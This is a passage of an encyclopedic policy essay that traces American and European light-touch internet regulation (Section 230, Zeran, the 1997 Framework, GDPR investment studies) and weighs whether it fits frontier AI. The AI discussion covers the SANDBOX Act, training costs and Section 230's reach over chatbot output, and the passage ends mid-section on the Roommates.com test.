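# Light-Touch Internet Regulation as a Model for Governing Advanced AI

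## How the internet came to be lightly regulated

Light-touch regulation is a policy of making few rules in advance and relying on markets, self-regulation and existing law unless a clear harm appears. The United States chose it for the internet in the second half of the 1990s, and the European Union adopted part of it in 2000. Some lawmakers now deciding how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) see that choice as a model, while others see it as a warning.

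No legislature passed the policy as a single law. It accumulated over about five years, out of a trial court's ruling, a short statute, two appeals, a White House policy paper and a European directive. It has four components, and a government can adopt any of them without the rest:

- Few ex ante rules, meaning duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as licensing, testing or reporting. In the 1990s anyone could open a website or a discussion forum without asking a regulator first.
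- Protection from liability. An online service does not have to pay for the harm its users' material causes, or has to pay only in defined circumstances. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour. It is a conditional safe harbour if the company keeps it only while it meets set duties, such as removing material after notice.
- Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by national law, so that a company does not face a different rule in each of fifty states.
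- Self-regulation: rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself, with or without a public authority behind it.

The ordinary law of fraud, contract, copyright and crime applied online in 1996 as it did elsewhere, so light-touch regulation did not mean having no law. It also differs from deregulation, which removes an industry's existing rules, as Congress did for the airlines in 1978. The internet had few rules of its own to remove, so officials had to decide whether to write some or extend the rules they had written for telephones and broadcasting.

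### Stratton Oakmont and the price of moderating

In the early 1990s many Americans went online through subscription services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL), which ran bulletin boards where members posted messages. It was unclear who would be liable for a libel posted on one of these boards. Brannon and Holmes (2024) describe the law at the time in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it prints as if it had written the words itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was passing on. In 1991 a federal court, in *Cubby v. CompuServe*, treated CompuServe as a distributor because it had little or no editorial control over the publications it carried.

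Prodigy was a harder case. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy had marketed itself as the family service. It compared itself to a newspaper, ran software that screened every post for offensive language, and used "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. Its lawyers pointed out that members posted 60,000 messages a day and that no staff could read them all.

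In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court, agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops or libraries. But he held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control. He foresaw the objection that services would now stop moderating, and replied that the market would pay a service for its extra control and the extra legal exposure that came with it.

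Prodigy had not yet lost the case, because the ruling left for trial whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care (MediaLawLetter, 1995). The parties settled before trial. According to the RCFP, a press-freedom group, Prodigy expressed regret without accepting responsibility, and Stratton Oakmont agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. By then the ruling had already caused alarm. *Online on Trial* (New Jersey Law Journal, 1995) said it "sent a brief shudder through the Internet".

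Together, the CompuServe and Prodigy rulings gave services a perverse incentive not to moderate. A company that deleted obscenities was liable for every libel it missed, while one that reviewed nothing was treated like a bookshop. In his reply about the market, Ain assumed that a family service could put a price on this risk, which is hard to do when strangers post 60,000 messages a day.

### Section 230

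Ain noted in his opinion that the Communications Decency Act, then before Congress, might displace his ruling. The Senate version of the bill made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed to protect minors by leaving the filtering to services and parents, and to stop the law from penalising services that tried to filter. On 4 August 1995 Cox told the House that the Prodigy ruling was "backward" and that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats regulating the Internet". The House approved their proposal by 420 votes to 4.

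The amendment became law on 8 February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Act. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that one specific purpose of the section was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. They also removed a clause, passed by the House, stating that the Act gave the Federal Communications Commission no authority over the internet. So Section 230 protected companies from lawsuits and from conflicting state law, but it did not rule out later federal regulation.

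The core of Section 230 is subsection (c), which has two paragraphs. Under the first, (c)(1), a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. For example, if a user of a neighbourhood forum falsely writes that a named baker puts chalk in her flour, and the baker sues the forum, her claim fails, usually at an early stage. She can still sue the person who wrote the post, if she can find out who that is.

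If the forum deletes the post and its writer sues, (c)(2) protects the forum. Under that provision, a service is not liable for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. The forum can therefore delete this post and overlook the next one without being liable for either, which solved Prodigy's problem.

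The protection doesn't cover the forum's own words. If its staff add a caption that repeats the accusation, the baker can sue over the caption. The statute calls the unprotected party an "information content provider", meaning anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Courts applying (c)(1) protect a defendant only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else.

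In practice, the two paragraphs overlap more than the baker's case suggests. Brannon and Holmes note that courts have also applied (c)(1) to removals, in which case a service doesn't have to show that it acted in good faith.

### What the courts took away and what they added

The other half of the Communications Decency Act lasted sixteen months. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" messages to a minor, or displayed "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. On 26 June 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* that both provisions violated freedom of speech. Seven justices joined the main opinion, and two dissented in part. The ban on sending obscene material to minors stayed in force because the Constitution does not protect obscenity.

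The government had relied on cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed tighter control of radio and television. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the reasons for those rulings did not apply to the internet. Broadcasting had a long history of government supervision, frequencies were scarce, and programmes reached people in their homes uninvited. Internet users seldom came across material by accident, and the internet had ample room for speakers. The Court therefore gave the internet full First Amendment protection.

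Section 230 survived *Reno* because nobody had challenged it. Congress had passed criminal penalties for indecency together with protection for services that filtered, and after *Reno* only the protection remained. The American settlement is therefore hard to describe as a considered design. Part of it was not a policy choice, since the Constitution limits what Congress can do about the content of speech.

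A bookseller who learns that a book is libellous and goes on selling it can be liable. It was still unclear whether the same was true of an online service that kept carrying libellous material after the victim had complained.

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement listed "Ken" as the contact, with the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he used it for his business. AOL promised to remove the advertisement, but new ones appeared, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL, arguing that Congress had protected online services only as publishers and that a distributor was still liable once notified of harmful material.

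In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. He reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, so the protection covers both. He also argued that if services were liable as distributors, they would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgement about it. Because a service would risk a lawsuit only by leaving a post up, it would take the post down whether or not it was false. Anyone who disliked a post could exploit this just by complaining. Companies would also stop looking for bad posts, because knowing about them would make the companies liable.

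For the baker this means that she can send the forum proof that the post is false, and the forum may leave it up.

Congress had the Prodigy case in mind when it enacted Section 230, not *Zeran*, which some popular accounts mistakenly place before the statute. The posts at issue in *Zeran* do predate the statute, but Zeran sued AOL on 23 April 1996, two and a half months after enactment, and the appeals court ruled on 12 November 1997.

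Lawyers and judges still dispute whether Wilkinson read the statute correctly. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique by a practising lawyer, argues that he went well beyond the text and its history when he found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision meant to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that liability after notice might have survived the statute. Other federal appeals courts have largely followed the *Zeran* decision, though Brannon and Holmes see signs of a retreat in some recent cases. The practical argument also had a weakness. AOL won on the written pleadings, before either side had presented evidence, so the court could only predict how liability after notice would affect online services.

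### The Framework of 1997

Five days after *Reno*, on 1 July 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It was a policy paper and bound nobody outside the government. Clinton (1997), in *Message to Internet Users on Electronic Commerce*, asked governments and companies to reach a worldwide consensus on its questions by the end of 1999. The White House expected online trade to reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century" if governments did not get in the way. The full text, which Reagle (1997), in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*, reprinted with notes for the web's main standards body, opens with five principles:

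1. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions, including new and unnecessary regulations, taxes and tariffs.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should aim for a legal environment that is "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple".
4. Governments should recognise the internet's unique qualities, and should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television fit it.
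5. Governments should facilitate electronic commerce globally, on principles that are consistent across state, national and international borders.

The administration's main argument was that business models changed so fast that attempts to regulate them "are likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if the rules named a particular technology. The fifth principle expressed a goal close to pre-emption but had no legal force. The binding pre-emption came from Section 230, which bars claims under any state or local law inconsistent with it.

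The paper allows for more government action than its five headings suggest. The administration accepted government action to ensure competition, prevent fraud, and protect privacy and intellectual property. It doubted that markets and self-regulation would solve every problem with electronic payments. It preferred industry's own privacy schemes but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if they failed. It was blunter about companies that collected information from children, saying that the problem needed prompt attention and that otherwise "government action may be required."

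The phrase "light touch" appears the following year in the Clinton Administration's *Joint Statement From Australia and the United States on Electronic Commerce* (30 November 1998). The two governments agreed to avoid unnecessary regulation and, where they had to regulate, to rely on "a 'light touch' regulatory environment". They preferred self-regulation where the market alone would not solve a problem, in some cases with legislation to make it effective. They also agreed to protect online consumers by enforcing existing consumer laws and amending them where the online market needed it.

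### Europe's version

The EU's counterpart is the *Directive on electronic commerce* of 8 June 2000. Member states had to write it into national law by 16 January 2002, according to EU Monitor's *E-commerce directive*. Article 4 barred states from requiring online services to obtain permission before opening, although services had to publish a name, an address and contact details. Article 3 had some of the effect of pre-emption in America, because a service followed the law of the country where it was established and other member states could not restrict it, with exceptions for such matters as crime, public health and the protection of minors and consumers. The Directive also encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

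European law differed from *Zeran* on liability. As Barata summarises it in *Directive 2000/31/EC on Certain Legal Aspects of Information Society Services*, companies that only transmit or temporarily store other people's data have their own exemptions. A company that hosts users' material is protected as long as it does not know of anything illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. Member states may not require services to monitor everything they carry.

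Under these rules, Kenneth Zeran's first call to a European service would have put it at risk of liability if it left the posts up. Wilkinson's fear that services would delete whatever anyone complained about applies fully here. The drafters' answer was fairly weak, requiring only that those who remove material respect freedom of expression and national procedures. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 added further duties but kept the condition that services must act once they know of illegal material to stay protected from liability.

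The Directive also left personal data protection to separate legislation. A 1995 European data protection law already applied in full to online services, so Europe did not follow the American preference for self-regulation on privacy, even at the height of the light-touch years.

### What stayed regulated, and who objected

America also had exceptions, some of them substantial. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law or federal criminal law, including the law on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. For copyright, Congress gave online services a separate, conditional safe harbour in 1998. Federal courts have also declined to let companies use Section 230 against the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, when it sues over deceptive practices. In a 2016 case against the marketing company LeadClick, for example, an appeals court held that the agency's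 claim rested on the company's own deception and did not treat LeadClick as the publisher of someone else's words.

The clearest ex ante rule of the period protected children's privacy. In October 1998, fifteen months after the Framework's warning, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Readers often confuse it with the Child Online Protection Act, passed the same month, which made it a crime for commercial websites to give minors access to material "harmful to minors," with fines of up to $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Courts blocked the second law, and it never took effect.

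On the day the Framework appeared, Ed Black, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called it "visionary" but "seriously flawed". He complained that the government did not follow its own principles (CCIA, 1997). It still restricted strong encryption and wanted a system that would let third parties recover the keys to private messages. A year earlier, it had also proposed copyright liability for online services that he thought was far too broad.

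Legal scholars disagreed about whether states could or should regulate the internet at all. David Johnson and David Post argued that it should largely govern itself because it had no borders. Jack Goldsmith replied that its differences from earlier media did not make it impossible or wrong for states to regulate it. Lawrence Lessig shared some of the distrust of government but warned that if states held back, companies would make the rules through the software and networks they controlled.

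### Frontier AI

Some policymakers would now extend this approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

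A developer makes an advanced AI model by training a very large neural network on text, computer code and images, then training it further on feedback and practice tasks. Nobody writes the model's answers in advance, and its makers cannot predict everything it will be able to do. More than a billion people use AI for tasks such as drafting letters, explaining medical results and writing programs, and mathematicians have used it to prove conjectures that had been open for decades.

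The models can also work as agents. When a developer connects one to a computer and gives it a goal, it chooses a step, carries it out, checks the result and continues, sometimes for hours and sometimes alongside many other agents. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Prodigy's bulletin board stored what members typed, but an agent told to repair a program may edit files, install software and send messages to strangers, and the person who gave the instruction may learn of these steps only afterwards.

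## The argument that what worked for the internet will work for AI

The case for governing AI as America governed the early internet has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Light rules caused the success of the American internet industry.
2. AI resembles the early internet in the respects that mattered.
3. Existing law can handle most of the harm that AI does.
4. Permissionless innovation should therefore be the default for AI.

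Permissionless innovation is the principle that anyone may release a new technology by default, and that those who object must prove that limits are needed. The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a product is safe enough before they release it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made this case to Congress more than once. He makes it most fully in *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (R Street Institute, 2024). He points first to the size of the American digital economy, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value added, about a tenth of GDP, and supported 8.9 million jobs. Of the world's 25 largest digital companies, 18 are American. Thierer credits the policy choices of the 1990s, above all the 1997 Framework, and argues that Europe's bureaucratic and risk-averse rules drove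 many of its best innovators and investors to the United States. He grants that the Framework's architect, Ira Magaziner, was sometimes too hopeful, for instance in thinking that the internet would make censorship "effectively impossible".

Thierer expects the Framework's main argument, that technology outruns the rules written for it, to hold for AI too. Scholars call this the pacing problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes the same point by comparing people who claim to know in 2026 where AI is heading to people who claimed in 1996 to know where the internet was heading. On this view, lawmakers should leave a general-purpose technology free and write narrow rules for specific uses that turn out to cause problems.

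Thierer makes four proposals:

- The freedom to write and run software should be the national default. A party or agency that opposes a new product should bear the burden of showing why it should not go ahead.
- Congress should create no new computing regulator and no licences for AI. Courts and existing policies can deal with problems as they develop.
- Agencies should review their existing rules, and the government should reform or retire those that hold AI back.
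- Congress should set a national framework and pre-empt conflicting or costly state and local rules.

The second and third proposals are compatible if "existing law" means general law, such as the law of fraud, negligence and discrimination, and the rules to be retired are those written for a particular older technology. Without that distinction they seem to conflict, since one relies on existing rules and the other removes them.

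None of the four asks for a Section 230 for AI. In 1996 Congress exempted online services from existing law on libel posted to bulletin boards. An AI company under Thierer's scheme would still face ordinary lawsuits, so he offers AI developers less protection from liability than platforms received.

In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) contrasted America's "try-first" philosophy with Europe's "regulate-first" one, but accepted that Congress might adopt light federal rules on safety, including transparency requirements or tailored liability. He wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety and security of frontier models.

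After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the two think tanks read the result differently. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato commentary, Londono (2026) observed that any heavy-handed bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He saw an opportunity for a modest law that addressed the core concerns. A month earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he had insisted that a federal law would help only if it pre-empted state rules. Thierer was more pessimistic in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), predicting investigations and subpoenas from Congress, no comprehensive law, and a growing number of state mandates.

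### The White House framework and the SANDBOX Act

This view seemed to have lost in October 2024, when Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, admired the Clinton Framework but thought it inconceivable that any leader would call for another like it. The White House has since published a similar framework. According to McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, the administration released its National Policy Framework for AI on 20 March 2026 as a guide for Congress. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), a sympathetic commentary from Truth on the Market, commends the framework for its light touch, its use of existing legal doctrines and its focus on harms over speculative risks, but says it gives little detail.

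The Trump administration has so far relied on agreement with AI companies to address safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier models with President Trump on 29 September 2026. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The most detailed piece of legislation in this vein is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced on 10 September 2025. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles more AI bills than any other committee in the Senate. A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement that lets a company try out a product without complying with some of the usual rules. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, explains how this one would work:

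1. A company applies for a waiver from a specific federal regulation and describes how it would reduce the foreseeable risks.
2. The agency responsible for the regulation decides. If it refuses, the company can appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has the final say.
3. A waiver lasts up to two years. The White House office can renew it four times, which makes ten years in all.
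4. Each year the office sends Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend permanently. Congress can then act by simple majority in both houses, without the Senate filibuster.

The office could also set up faster procedures for particular regulations. It would need the agencies' approval, but if they refused, the office could appeal and then decide the appeal itself.

Businesses have already told the White House which federal rules they find obstructive, and Kraus gives examples. The Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they denied an application for credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport regulations that assume a human driver.

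The bill would allow waivers of regulations, but not of Acts of Congress, state laws or a consumer's right to sue. Cruz told a hearing that the sandbox was "NOT a free pass" and that conduct which is illegal without AI would remain illegal with it, according to his prepared remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* (2025). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026). The bill has not become law. The last step listed in Legisletter's *S. 2750* is its referral to Cruz's own committee on the day he introduced it.

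The SANDBOX Act resembles only part of the Clinton approach, though Cruz presents it as a return to that approach. It would suspend existing agency rules for banks, vehicles and much else, which makes it closer to deregulation and to Thierer's third proposal. It also isn't permissionless, because a company has to apply and persuade somebody in government.

### What happened when the law changed

Thierer's evidence for the first premise is largely that success followed the policy, and that Europe chose a different policy and did worse. Many critics of the platforms accept some of this. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, write that Section 230 is widely credited with making the modern internet possible, and then blame it for disinformation and damage to children's mental health.

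The contrast between a lightly regulated America and a strictly regulated Europe is less clear than it looks. Europe was stricter about privacy and about complaints to hosts, but its directive of 2000 was largely light-touch, and the American government was meanwhile suing Microsoft under antitrust law, as Kraus points out.

Economists have tested narrower claims by looking at what investors and developers did when a law changed. One such change came from a copyright case over a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision announced in 2006. The recorder kept each customer's recordings on Cablevision's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued and won in the trial court, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in August 2008. The reversal eased the fear that a company storing its customers' media would be infringing copyright.

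The Harvard economist Josh Lerner used the ruling as a natural experiment. *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (Lerner 2017, first released in 2011) compares venture capital for cloud computing companies in the United States and in the EU, where the ruling did not apply. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one place with the change in the other, which removes the effect of lasting differences between the two, such as the size of their capital markets.

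Lerner's data covered 243 companies. Between 2006 and 2010, the cloud companies' share of venture capital invested in information technology rose about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in the EU. He estimated the extra American investment at between $728 million and $1.3 billion over two and a half years, depending on the statistical model. When he ran the same test on internet companies in general, which the ruling should not have affected much, he found no such rise.

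The finding calls for caution because the main comparison rests on forty data points, one per quarter for each region, and the ruling came six weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The effect also lost statistical significance when Lerner added companies that sell "software as a service" and similar products. He had expected this because such firms seldom store other people's copyrighted material, but it means the finding depends on which companies he counted. The CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, funded the study. In *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), Lerner and Greg Rafert later added French and German rulings against the technology companies, and differences between American judicial circuits, to the comparison and again found significant effects on investment.

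In Lerner's data, American cloud companies raised an average of $131 million a quarter in the ten quarters before the ruling, while European ones raised $7 million. The American lead was about nineteen to one before the ruling and about twenty-one to one after it. The favourable ruling seems to have attracted investment, but it can't explain a gap that already existed.

The other studies concern the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a lawful basis for using personal data, often informed consent, and gives people rights to see and erase that data. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018.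 After the law became enforceable, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

Those figures cover only about four months under the new law. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), covers a longer period, from January 2014 to April 2019, and finds 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to the United States, as summarised in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 30% for companies up to three years old and 31% for those that depended most on data. It was largest in the first six months, and some of it persisted for the next six.

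The 26% fall is relative to America, so Europe may have lost a smaller or larger share of its deals. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap widened by two deals, because Europe lost one and America gained one. American companies with European customers also had to comply with the law, which biases the estimate in the other direction. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU after the law took effect and moved towards companies nearer home. Joint deals, often led by a European investor, made up for part of the decline.

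In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave. In the quarters after it took effect, the arrival of new apps fell by half. The number of new apps that went on to succeed also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. If developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, a drop in launches will also reduce the number of successful apps.

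Using an economic model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues also estimated that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. The estimate excludes any gains in privacy, and the surviving apps did become less intrusive.

None of these studies measures the effect of Section 230. The Cablevision research comes closest because it deals with the liability of a company that stores things for its customers, but that liability is for copyright infringement, which Section 230 excludes. The GDPR research measures what happened when Europe added ex ante rules to a mature industry, whereas Section 230 removed liability from an industry that hardly existed. Section 230 also took effect across the whole country at once, in February 1996, so there is no unaffected state to compare with, and very little commercial web existed beforehand. The case that Section 230 built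 the American internet may well be right, but it rests on history and legal reasoning.

### Other explanations for America's lead

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024) that Europe's shortage of large technology companies is due to factors other than its digital rules. A European start-up has to expand across many languages and legal systems, and it has access to less venture capital. Bankruptcy law in much of Europe has been harsher on founders who fail. The United States has also been better at attracting skilled migrants, who have founded or led many of its technology companies.

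Public money also belongs on the list. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, and the National Science Foundation paid for its successor. By the time the Clinton administration asked the private sector to lead, the government had been funding the technology for nearly thirty years.

The timing supports Bradford. Kraus, who takes Cruz's version of this history seriously, notes that most of the EU's major technology laws came after the American giants were already dominant. He finds Cruz's argument stronger on the absence of EU-wide policy, which leaves companies to deal with 27 national regimes. But a single strict law might fix that fragmentation as well as a single light one.

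Defenders of the first premise can reasonably reply that several of Bradford's causes are themselves legal rules. She has therefore shown only that privacy and platform law may be a smaller part of the explanation, not that law is unimportant. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in "How Law Made Silicon Valley" (2014) that American limits on liability for online services and for copyright, along with weak privacy law, gave the country's start-ups an advantage over those in Europe and Asia. Research funding can't fully explain the American lead either, since Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a publicly funded European laboratory. Europe's languages and bankruptcy laws also can't explain why its venture deals fell in May 2018, since neither changed then.

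The drop in deals is the best evidence on Thierer's side, but it supports a weaker premise than his. It supports the premise that broad and uncertain ex ante rules can reduce the number of new companies and products, at least for a year or two. Nobody knows how much of America's lead came from not having such rules, because nobody has separated that effect from the effects of funding, immigration and the common market.

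The evidence for AI itself is thinner. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said that regulation had delayed their products. The figure was 44% among American developers, even though the United States has hardly any federal law specific to AI, so some of the regulatory delay that companies report must come from older, more general rules.

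### A website in 1997 and a training run in 2026

The second premise is that AI resembles the early internet in the ways that matter for regulation. The two are clearly alike in how hard it is to predict their development. Few people in 1996 foresaw social media, and AI developers cannot predict everything a new model will be able to do.

Starting an internet business in the 1990s could cost little. In 1997 a .com address cost $100 for the first two years, and renting space on a server cost perhaps a few tens of dollars a month. Pierre Omidyar had started eBay two years earlier as a side project on his personal website. Light rules are attractive when anybody can enter a market for a few hundred dollars, because people will try thousands of experiments, most of them small, and a licence fee or a compliance department would end many of them.

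Training a frontier model costs something like a million times as much. In "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the hardware and energy for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would reach roughly $550 million in 2026. This extrapolation could be well off, since developers seldom publish their costs and keep finding cheaper ways to train. But it leaves out staff and failed experiments, and even a tenth of that sum is far beyond a hobbyist's means.

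A supporter of light rules can fairly object that this compares the wrong things. Most AI companies build products on someone else's model instead of training a frontier model themselves. They either pay for it by use or download an open one. A two-person company that sells software for reading medical bills is the right comparison for the 1997 website, and it can start almost as cheaply.

That seems right, but it means the premise has to be assessed separately for companies that build on AI models and companies that train them. The early internet had an expensive layer too. Most Americans went online over telephone lines, and federal law had long treated the owners of those lines as common carriers, required to serve anyone on published terms. Lightly regulated websites therefore relied on a regulated network. If the medical-bills company corresponds to the website, the frontier developer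 is in some ways more like the telephone company. The internet precedent then supports light rules for people who build on AI models, but offers much less support for light rules for the few companies that train the most capable ones.

### Start-ups, open models and the largest companies

Google and Facebook did not exist when Congress passed Section 230, so the law was not written to protect them. The frontier AI companies of 2026, by contrast, are already among the most valuable businesses in the world or are backed by such businesses. *Governing the AI transition*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, draws a lesson about size from the 1996 telecommunications law that included Section 230. Congress had hoped telephone, cable and new companies would compete with one another, but in the paper's words, "scale won" over the next thirty years.

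Thierer answers that heavy rules would make this worse. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over billions in revenue and a small one cannot. He quotes the saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". The GDPR findings partly support him, since investment fell most for the youngest companies. Jia and colleagues also cite theoretical work by other economists in which privacy rules burden every firm but harm small and new ones most. In November 2026 Thierer warned that the spread of state laws would burden small application providers and put the future of open-source AI in doubt.

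Legislators can meet part of this objection by exempting small companies, such as by setting a threshold for revenue or for the computing power used in training. That would spare the medical-bills company. Exemptions work less well for open models, because a developer that has published a model for download cannot watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it offered the model only through its own service. No threshold would enable that developer to comply with a law that requires control over later use. If developers stopped publishing open models, small companies that build on them would lose them.

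So the argument about start-ups counts against rules that cover everyone who builds or uses AI, but it counts little against rules confined to the largest developers. Thierer's proposals go further than this argument supports. In 2025 he asked Congress to pre-empt state regulation of frontier laboratories in particular, arguing that such rules spill over state borders and that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified information. Those are reasons to replace state rules with federal ones, but they don't show that the federal rules should be light.

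The SANDBOX Act raises a similar doubt. Its supporters include advocates for small technology companies and the chip designer Arm, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements. But applying for a waiver, negotiating its terms and appealing a refusal to the White House also require paperwork, which the companies with the best lawyers will handle better.

### The burden of proof

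The third premise, that existing law can handle most AI harms, has some support in practice. As Cruz told the Senate, judges are already applying consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI. The Massachusetts attorney general's office said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI systems as they do in any other context.

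Cruz's bill, however, rests on the complaint that many existing rules fit AI badly. Kraus gives the example of vehicle regulations written for human drivers, which can obstruct driverless cars for no good reason and may not cover how the cars' software should behave. Repealing these regulations would remove the obstruction, but driverless cars arguably also need new standards, which someone would have to write either before or after the first accidents.

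The burden of proof decides what happens when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Permissionless innovation lets the product go on sale, while the precautionary principle makes it wait. The argument for letting it go ahead is that wrongly blocking a product is less visible than wrongly releasing one. When a bad product reaches the public, there are victims and news reports. When a regulator blocks a good one, people don't know what they have missed, so the regulator never hears from them. Janßen and colleagues' estimate of missing apps is a rare attempt to count such losses. A default that favours release corrects for this bias. It works well when people notice mistakes early and can undo them, but badly when no later lawsuit can repair the harm.

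A second difficulty, which the internet did not present in the same form, is that the developer holds the evidence outsiders would need to prove a danger. An objector in 1997 could look at a website or a bulletin board and see what was wrong with it. Kenneth Zeran, for example, knew exactly which posts he wanted AOL to remove. Someone who suspects that a frontier model could help an amateur build a weapon cannot establish this from its advertising. The developer has the test results, knows how it trained the model, and often has a stronger unreleased version. Requiring outsiders to prove the danger without access to this evidence is close to deciding the question against them in advance. The transparency requirements that Thierer is willing to consider would ease this problem, but a duty to disclose test results before release is itself an ex ante rule.

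## Whether an AI company is a host or a speaker

Thierer does not ask Congress for an AI version of Section 230, but a company sued over its chatbot can still try to use the existing law. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", so the company's chances depend mostly on whether someone else provided the chatbot's output. If a post on the neighbourhood forum says the baker puts chalk in her flour, she cannot sue the forum, because somebody else wrote the post. If a chatbot makes the same accusation when a customer asks about her shop, it is hard to say who else provided it.

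The statute's definition of such a provider covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, so two parties can both be providers of the same sentence. A company therefore loses its protection if it helped create or develop the material, even if a user was also involved.

### The test from Roommates.com

A literal reading of "development" could eliminate the protection, since a forum that files a post under a heading has arguably helped to develop the post. Many courts use a narrower reading, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Under this reading, a company loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

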